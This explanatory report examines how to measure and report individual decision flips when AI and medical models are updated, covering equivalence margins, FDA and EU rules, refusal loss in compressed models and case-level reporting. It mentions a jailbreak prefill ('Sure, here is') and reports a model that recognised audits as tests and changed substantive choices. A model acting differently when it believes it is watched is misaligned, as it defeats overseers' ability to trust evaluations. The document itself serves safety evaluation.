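### Limits in studies of language models

Kaya used an *equivalence margin* of ±5 percentage points. A compressed model counts as equivalent to the original if the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely within that margin. This is stricter than finding no significant shift, because a small or noisy test can easily miss a shift but is unlikely to produce an interval narrow enough to fit within the margin. When Kaya gave Llama-3.2-3B the start of a compliant reply, the 4-bit version met the standard with the automatic grader's labels (−3.0 to +3.0 points) but not with human labels (−9.1 to +10.7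 points).

The margin limits the net shift but not the number of flips. In the test that Llama passed, 104 of the 562 labels changed, 52 in each direction. Some of those changes were probably noise, because the 8-bit version also changed about 10% of labels. But the ±5-point margin would have allowed them even if they were all real.

Kadadekar's rule for hidden danger also sets limits on averages. It flags a model whose quality score is within 2 points of the baseline and whose refusal rate is at least 10 points lower. Kadadekar calls such bands practical tolerances and did not run a formal equivalence test on each version. The rule suits its purpose of showing that quality scores can miss large failures, but it would be much too lenient as a release criterion, because a model whose refusal rate fell by 9 points would not be flagged.

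A developer can also set the limit relative to the noise floor. *Digital Pathology* describes a study that supported the FDA's authorization of digital microscope slides. When pathologists re-read cases at least four weeks after the first diagnosis, the disagreement rate was 4.6% with glass slides and 4.9% with digital ones. A limit of 2% on all disagreements would have failed the glass slides too. But the noise floor only helps to show whether a change had an effect, so the developer still has to decide how much of an effect is acceptable.

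A developer could also set a limit on the loss on the worst-affected questions. Zhang and colleagues don't propose one, but it could be based on their Worst-tail Degradation, the average loss among the worst-affected tenth of questions. Some questions always land in that tenth by chance, so the limit has to allow for this. They estimate the effect of chance by resampling replies to the unaltered questions and treating some as replies to the altered ones. They also describe using one set of replies to find the worst questions and another to measure the loss. Either way, the measure requires many replies. With 40 replies to each of 500 questions, one model needs 20,000 per benchmark.

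One-tenth is a convention, and averaging over the worst tenth can still understate a serious failure. With 500 questions, the worst tenth is 50 questions. If accuracy falls from 100% to zero on one question and doesn't change on the others, the Worst-tail Degradation is only 2 points.

### Limits in medicine

Medical regulators, who have dealt with updates to safety-critical software for longer, mostly specify a procedure rather than numerical limits.

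Under the FDA's nonbinding guidance, a manufacturer can describe planned changes when it first seeks authorization, along with the tests and acceptance criteria each change must satisfy. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The current version of the guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

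In one example in the 2024 text, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to reduce false alarms. Its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) must stay within "z%" of the original device's. The FDA leaves z blank because the example is hypothetical, and says a real plan should include specific criteria whenever possible.

The FDA also wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one. Otherwise small losses could add up. If the limit is 2 points and each of five updates loses 1.5, every update passes against its predecessor, but the device ends up 7.5 points worse than the one the FDA authorized.

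The guidance comes closest to addressing individual flips in a question about whether the manufacturer will rerun past patients' data, if available, on the updated model, and whether it plans to tell patients about clinically meaningful differences.

The manufacturer of Fibresolve, a lung-disease detector, required that neither sensitivity nor specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears) fall by more than 10 points from version 1 to version 2, allowing for sampling error. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer. Version 2 passed easily, with sensitivity up 3.6 points and specificity up 1.4.

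The margin came from the lower confidence bound of version 1's performance. Version 1's sensitivity was 41.0%, with a lower bound of 31.0%, which presumably explains the 10 points. If so, the margin reflects how few patients with the disease the study had, not how much harm a missed diagnosis does. A 10-point fall from 41% would lose about a quarter of the cases the detector finds.

The two versions agreed on 96.7% of patients, so about 10 decisions flipped. Version 2 got 6 more patients right overall, so 8 flips were beneficial and 2 were harmful. Those 2 are 0.9% of the 222 patients whom version 1 had classified correctly, with a Wilson interval of 0.2% to 3.2%. The paper doesn't report this figure, which is more informative than the 10-point margin about how the update affected individual patients.

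Other rules leave similar gaps:

- **Europe.** The EU AI Act exempts changes that the provider defined in advance from a new assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that it doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.
- **China.** According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, the device regulator treats retraining on new data as a major change if performance differs significantly from the last registered version. This makes the outcome depend on the size of the test. A small test could miss a serious loss, while a huge one could make a trivial difference count as major.
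- **Laboratories.** *Relevance of the College of American Pathologists guideline* describes a rule that laboratories should check digital slides on at least 60 cases for each use. By the 3/n rule, 60 cases without an error rule out error rates above about 5%. In the studies it reviewed, 68% had fewer than 60 cases and 24% had fewer than 20, which is too few to rule out an error rate of 14%.

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, conclude that US and EU rules specify what manufacturers must do but give no thresholds. Their system for managing updates, demonstrated on sepsis prediction, rejects a model if its sensitivity is below 65% and sends it for clinical review if sensitivity falls more than 1.5 points below a fixed reference. They call these numbers illustrative and say that real thresholds require a hazard analysis or published clinical benchmarks.

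| Source | Limit | What it restricts | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaya | ±5 points | Net shift in harmful replies or compliance | Convention |
| Kadadekar | 2 and 10 points | Fall in quality and in refusal rate | Practical tolerance |
| Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues | 10 points | Fall in sensitivity or specificity | Uncertainty about version 1 |
| Afdideh and colleagues | 65% and 1.5 points | Level of sensitivity and fall in it | Illustration |

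None of these numbers is derived from a stated amount of harm, and all of them limit averages, so flips that cancel out could pass every one. The closest thing to a harm-based limit on individual decisions is the rule from Träuble and colleagues, which assumes that the harm of a negative flip counts ten times as much as the benefit of a positive one.

### Testing fragile cases first

Flips are concentrated among prompts where the decision has a small margin, so a developer can find more flips by running those prompts more often. When margins aren't available, the developer can look for unstable outputs instead, which a program can detect without grading the replies. Output instability was the best predictor of safety flips in Kadadekar's batching study, although with only 15 models, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.97.

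Screening helps find flips but is a poor way to show that they are rare. Suppose 10% of prompts are near-ties and the rest are clear-cut. A developer tests 3,000 near-ties and 300 clear-cut prompts and finds no flips. The near-ties could still flip at a rate of 0.1%, which would be 0.01% of all prompts. The clear-cut prompts could flip at a rate of 1%, which would be 0.9% of all prompts. Almost all the remaining uncertainty is therefore about the clear-cut prompts, which the developer tested lightly. These probably include many of the most dangerous requests, because a well-trained model refuses those by a wide margin.

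A screen can also look more reliable than it is. Kadadekar's score, based on the wording of refusals, caught all ten risky models, but the lower bound of the Wilson interval for that result is 72%, and even that is optimistic for models outside the data used to fit the score. Kadadekar sensibly recommends using the score only to send models for further testing, never to exempt them from it.

### Limiting harmful flips only

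A limit on all flips would also restrict corrections of old mistakes. Suppose a baseline refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and an update refuses all 1,000. The flip rate is 10%, so a 5% limit would block the update, although every flip is an improvement. Similarly, the 8 patients whom the Fibresolve update newly classified correctly would have accounted for most of its permitted flips.

A limit could instead apply only to harmful flips, and data from Zhang and colleagues show how much difference this can make. On GPQA, a science test, irrelevant text changed accuracy by an average of 13.6 points per question for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 11.3 for Mistral Large 3, so a limit on all changes would favour Mistral. But among the worst-affected tenth of questions, accuracy fell by 21.5 points for Gemini and 53.2 for Mistral.

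A limit on harmful flips can also catch losses that an improved average hides. The 4-bit Llama in Kaya's study complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than the original overall, but it complied with 13 of the 220 prompts (5.9%) that the original had not fulfilled. Some of these flips may be noise or grading errors, but a developer would want to read the replies before concluding that the compressed model is at least as safe.

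This approach requires labeling each prompt with the right decision. Where reviewers can't agree on the label, the developer can't call a flip harmful or beneficial, so it makes more sense to review the flip than to count it against a limit. Harmless requests need a separate limit on new refusals, because a limit on lost refusals doesn't count them.

### Rare requests and attackers

The 3/n rule gives a limit for requests like the ones in the test. It assumes the evaluator drew the test requests at random from the traffic, which is rarely true of standard sets of harmful prompts. Kadadekar's tests, for example, left out multi-turn attacks and prompts in languages other than English.

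Even a random sample can miss a rare subject. If 1 in 10,000 refused requests concerns a particular toxin, a sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing none of them. The changed version could answer every request about that toxin and still pass a 0.1% limit. A separate limit for each dangerous subject solves this only for subjects the developer thinks of.

Attackers raise the risk because they search for failures. If the flip rate is 0.1%, someone who tries 3,000 different prompts at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one flip. This is the same calculation that underlies the 3/n rule. Real attackers would need fewer attempts because they can learn from each refusal and share the prompts that work.

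The effect of an update can also depend on the type of attack. When Kaya made the replies to the jailbreak prompts begin with "Sure, here is", the 4-bit Llama's 10.3-point drop in compliance shrank to 1.3 points, which chance could explain. Llama's shift was towards refusal, but Qwen2.5-3B shifted towards harm, and a developer who tested it only on the jailbreaks would have missed this.

A developer can reduce this risk by having testers attack both versions with new prompts before release, but the testers won't find everything. In its guidance, the FDA therefore also asks manufacturers how they will monitor a device after an update and whether they have criteria for going back to the previous version.

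## When safety evaluations need to report individual cases

An update can leave a model's error rate unchanged but move the errors to different cases. An evaluator who has counted these flips still has to decide whether anyone else needs to see them. That depends partly on whether it matters ethically which cases go wrong when the total harm stays the same.

### When errors move from some patients to others

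Suppose a hospital updates the model it uses to identify emergency patients who need to see a doctor immediately. Of the 1,000 patients who arrive with a life-threatening condition in a year, each version would miss 50, but only 10 patients would be missed by both. The new version would therefore miss 40 patients whom the old one would have caught, and catch 40 whom the old one would have missed.

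Kallus argues that a change with no average effect cannot seriously be called harmless, because it can still leave a sizeable group worse off. On this view, fairness concerns the welfare of individuals as well as the average.

But the same argument counts against keeping the old version, because that would fail the other 40 patients, who have just as strong a claim. If all 80 cases are equally serious and nothing else differs, the flips are no reason to prefer either version.

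It also matters whether anyone could have predicted which patients the new version would newly miss. If the new misses are scattered at random, every patient faces a 5% chance of a miss under either version, so nobody's prospects have worsened. But suppose 100 of the patients are people whose heart attacks cause unusual symptoms, and all 40 new misses are among them. Their risk of a miss has risen from 5% to 45%, while everyone else's has fallen from 5% to 0.6%. The hospital could report this with an average for that group, but only if it had thought to define the group. Case-level results let other people look for groups that the hospital overlooked.

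If the hospital runs the new version on people already on a waiting list, 40 identifiable people lose their priority. Each of them can reasonably ask why, and telling them that somebody else moved up doesn't answer the question. Staff also need to know who these people are so they can check on them.

Two other arguments for looking at individual cases rest on the claim that the total harm does change. One is about reliance. Suppose the nurses have learned which patients the old version tends to miss, and they catch 40 of its 50 misses, so 10 patients slip through. The updated version also misses 50 patients, but 40 of those misses are new. The nurses catch 8 of the 10 misses that both versions share and none of the new ones, so 42 patients slip through. Until the nurses relearn where the model is weak, the hospital's error rate is about four times as high, even though the model's is the same.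 Bansal and colleagues found a loss of this kind in their game with an AI adviser.

The other argument for reporting individual cases is that some misses are more severe than others. Even life-threatening conditions differ in how long treatment can wait, so 40 new misses can do more harm than the 40 they replaced. An average weighted by severity would show this if people agreed on the weights. Where they disagree, a breakdown by severity lets readers apply their own weights.

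### When the cases are test prompts

An evaluator uses 500 benchmark prompts to estimate what a chatbot will do with millions of others. Those 500 usually aren't requests from actual users. If the new version fails on prompt 17 instead of prompt 212, and the two failures are equally dangerous, the estimate is the same and no user is worse off.

Yorke draws the line by how people use the results. Ranking two chatbots depends on the overall score. Individual verdicts matter when someone uses them to train another model, to flag replies for safety review or to decide on a release. They were also too unstable in that study for a list from one run to mean much. Over 17 runs, which covered eight sets of grading instructions, only 131 of 496 prompts always had the same winner or always tied. (Averages have limits too. Three identical grading runs placed the same model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.)

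The case for averages is weaker when the benchmark measures refusals. Attackers don't send requests at random, so it matters whether the remaining failures concern fraud or nerve agents. The old and new versions are also often available together, as when people can download both a model and its compressed copies. In the opening example, two versions each complied with 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 50 of those requests were the same. An attacker who can use either version gets help with 150 requests, even though both versions have the same refusal rate.

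### Conditions for reporting cases

An average is enough when even the worst set of flips it allows would be acceptable. If the new version refuses 99.9% of harmful requests, at most 0.1% of those requests can have flipped from refusal to compliance, and a developer who could tolerate that many flips doesn't need to count them. Rates in the middle of the range allow far more flips, so they are a reason to report individual cases, or at least to count flips.

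Severe or irreversible errors are a reason to report individual cases even when the average safety metric is 99.9%. A beneficial flip elsewhere can't undo a patient's death, and one new answer explaining how to make a pathogen may do more harm than a thousand corrected answers about song lyrics prevent. For errors like these, readers need to know what changed as well as how often.

Decisions about identified people also require case-level records, though usually not public ones. The hospital has to know which patients lost priority, and those patients have to be able to challenge the decision.

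Finally, a developer may claim that one version can replace another. That is a claim about individual decisions, and equal averages don't support it.

An average is enough when none of these conditions holds. It can be used to rank models, track progress over time or estimate how often an ordinary user will encounter a failure. It can also justify rejecting an update: if the refusal rate on dangerous requests falls from 90% to 60%, the update should be rejected whatever the individual results are.

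### A proposal to publish every result

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) goes further and argues that case-level results should accompany benchmark scores by default, wherever law and ethics allow. For each item (a benchmark question, also called an instance), evaluators would publish the question, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. Evaluators already produce this data when they run a benchmark, but routinely discard it after computing the average.

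The paper introduces OpenEval to show that the idea is practical. OpenEval contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, though the number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252. Each record stores the original question separately from the exact text the model received, along with the model's configuration. If two versions of a model answered the same items under the same conditions, anyone could count the flips without running either version.

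The paper's evidence is mostly about faults in benchmarks. One analysis covers 66 models and 567 questions from the knowledge test MMLU. For each question, it correlates the models' scores on that question with their scores on all the others. The correlation was 0.84 for one question, so models that did well overall usually got it right. For two others it was near zero or negative. Such a question may be ambiguous, or its official answer may be wrong. A wrong official answer reverses the meaning of a flip, because a model that corrects its mistake appears to have got worse.

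Another analysis covers bAbI Task 15, a set of simple deduction puzzles. For example, if wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, what is Emily afraid of? The paper grouped the puzzles by which models solved them, and the groups closely matched the answers. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" into another, and nearly all the "mouse" and "cat" puzzles into the third. The scores therefore seem to depend partly on which animals a model tends to name. An update that made a model favour "mouse" over "wolf" could make it fail many puzzles it used to solve and solve many it used to fail, with little effect on its average score.

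On MMLU-Pro, the harder successor to MMLU, differences between 72 models seemed to depend more on the kind of reasoning required, such as multi-step calculation, than on the school subject. This finding is tentative because GPT-5 suggested the labels for the kinds of reasoning and people then revised them. If it is right, breaking down flips by subject could miss a loss confined to one kind of reasoning.

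These results are good evidence that averages hide defects in the tests themselves. They support reporting flips only indirectly, because none of the analyses compares two versions of a model or covers lost refusals.

### What a useful report contains

For yes-or-no outcomes, Kallus shows that the average effect and the fraction negatively affected together summarize how individuals fared. A minimal report therefore needs only one number beyond the usual shift, which is the share of harmful flips. The share of beneficial flips follows by addition. But this treats all errors as equally bad, so a safety report should give the two-by-two table separately for each category and level of severity. Here is an invented example:

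| Category and severity | Both refuse | Harmful flips | Beneficial flips | Both comply | Flips when the baseline is rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, extreme | 196 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fraud, serious | 250 | 12 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| Copyright, moderate | 170 | 45 | 42 | 43 | 78 |
| All requests | 616 | 60 | 60 | 64 | 100 |

Each version refuses 676 of the 800 requests, or 84.5%. Their decisions differ on 15% of requests, but most of these flips are on copyright requests, which flip almost as often when the baseline is run twice. The three flips on weapons requests are only 2.5% of all flips, but they are the ones to read first because they are the most dangerous and the baseline rerun produced none like them.

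The rest of the report should let someone else repeat the comparison:

- **Repeat runs.** Give the number of replies per prompt and each version's disagreement with itself.
- **Grader.** Name the model or people who labelled the replies, quote their instructions and say how often human reviewers agreed with them, especially on the flips.
- **Serving settings.** These include the temperature, numerical precision, batch size, software version, system prompt and any filters around the model.
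- **The cases.** Include every flip in the most severe categories, with both replies. For the others, a random sample that includes some prompts that didn't flip is enough, provided the report explains how the evaluator drew it.

For the three weapons requests, one reply from before and one from now are weak evidence of a change. Reporting "refused 20 times out of 20 before and 4 times out of 20 now" is far more useful than reporting "flipped".

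### Objections to publishing cases

The most serious objection is that a list of dangerous requests a model newly answers is a guide for attackers. The replies may be dangerous too. This is a good reason not to publish the list, but a weaker reason to withhold the table. An attacker learns from the table that a few weapons requests succeed, but could also infer this from a refusal rate of 98%. The developer can publish the table and show the requests to an auditor or regulator.

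Publication can also spoil a test, because developers may train on the prompts, even by accident. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that openness can help, because developers can filter known test items out of their training data and outsiders can look for signs of contamination. It also suggests holding some items back, restricting access to registered researchers, or delaying release until an evaluation cycle ends. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet established how well these safeguards work. Delaying release also works poorly for hazardous prompts, because publishing a request for a nerve agent recipe is no safer a year later if an available model still answers it.

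Privacy is a problem when the cases come from patients or real conversations. Removing names may not be enough if the details are unusual, and even a table can identify someone if it shows one flip in a category with one patient. Evaluators usually hide very small counts, but severe categories often have the smallest counts, so an independent reviewer still needs to see the original data.

Reporting individual cases from a single run takes little extra work, because the replies already exist. According to the position paper, the work is mainly converting, checking and uploading them, although a shared archive needs long-term funding. Repeat runs require more replies. Generating twenty replies to each of 800 prompts from both versions produces 32,000 replies. An evaluator can avoid most of that by repeating only the severe categories and a random sample of the rest.

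A list of flipped cases is unstable when requests flip almost as often on a rerun, as the copyright ones do. Counts and refusal probabilities are better evidence for those requests. Instability is a weaker reason to omit the list in the severe categories, where the evaluator can rerun every flip and publish the result.

Publishing tables and giving an auditor private access to the cases answers most of these objections, but the public then has to trust the auditor. That is easier if the auditor chooses which cases to inspect and can publish conclusions without the developer's approval.

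### What laboratories report

The summaries of Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany new models, compare versions mainly by their overall results. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 "performs comparably" to Opus 4.8 on harmlessness and related tests. It also describes Sonnet 5 as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 and calls the results for Mythos 5.1 "mixed" compared with Mythos 5.

Opus 5 responded harmlessly to a high share of single-turn harmful requests and refused few benign ones. Such rates leave little room for flips, but saying that a model performed "comparably" doesn't show which harmful requests account for the remaining failures. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but they may still block some requests that used to get through.

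According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the latest system card found that in 43% of automated audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. If both models faced the same scenarios once each, the classification changed on between 8% and 78% of them. Mythos 5.2 may have reacted to the same scenarios as Mythos 5.1 plus a few more, or to a largely different set. cheema criticizes the card for unclear wording, incomplete disclosure, and offering almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A breakdown by scenario would at least show whether the awareness was common in the tests that matter most for safety.

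OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, including a refusal rate and a ratio of misbehaviour flags, are also overall comparisons. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI outlined in July 2026 how its safety and transparency work fits the EU's code for general-purpose AI.

### What the EU Code requires

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how companies that sign it will meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter covers risks from the most capable general-purpose models, such as large cyberattacks and biological weapons. Before releasing a model, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report that includes all evaluation results relevant to understanding these risks. The report must also explain how the company scored the tests and how scores compare across versions of the model.

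It must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If particular records of a model's actions materially affect the understanding of a risk, the company must include those too. The AI Office can later request a "sufficiently large number" of further samples.

Five samples can help a regulator see what a test looks like and whether the grading is sensible, but they are far too few to find flips. If 1% of decisions flipped, five random prompts would include a flipped one about 5% of the time. A 95% chance of including one would take about 300 prompts. The regulator would also need both versions' replies to the same prompts. The sampling rule doesn't require companies to pair replies this way, so the AI Office would have to ask them to.

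The Code's examples of good practice include many of the precautions that flip counts need, such as repeating evaluations under different conditions, measuring statistical power and keeping human graders blind. The regulator, the AI Office, gets the full report, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The company also publishes a summary where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it can remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. Flip tables would fit easily into the summary, and the flipped cases into the full report.

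The Code is weakest on claims that one version can replace another. A company can treat a version as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. It then doesn't need an outside evaluation or a public summary. The benchmark condition makes sense for dangerous abilities, since a less capable model can do less harm. But a compressed model can score the same or lower on ability benchmarks and still have lost many of its refusals, as several of Kadadekar's compressed models did.

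Another condition should catch such cases, because it rules out any *known* difference, including in safety measures, that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater. This works when the difference is obvious. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Nobody would treat Mythos as equivalent to Fable just because their ability scores matched. Lost refusals are harder to notice. A developer who never compared the decisions of two versions of a model would not know of any difference, so developers who check less can meet the condition more easily. Requiring companies to count harmful flips before they can use the exemption would fix this.

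Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to press for such evidence by demanding documents and running its own evaluations, and it can also request corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access to documents is not enough, because companies also decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nothing compels them to disclose that these were choices. It proposes a public classification that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Such a classification could naturally include the choice between reporting an average and reporting individual cases. The complaint is somewhat overstated for companies that have signed the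 Code, since they must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request, though the public has no right to see them.
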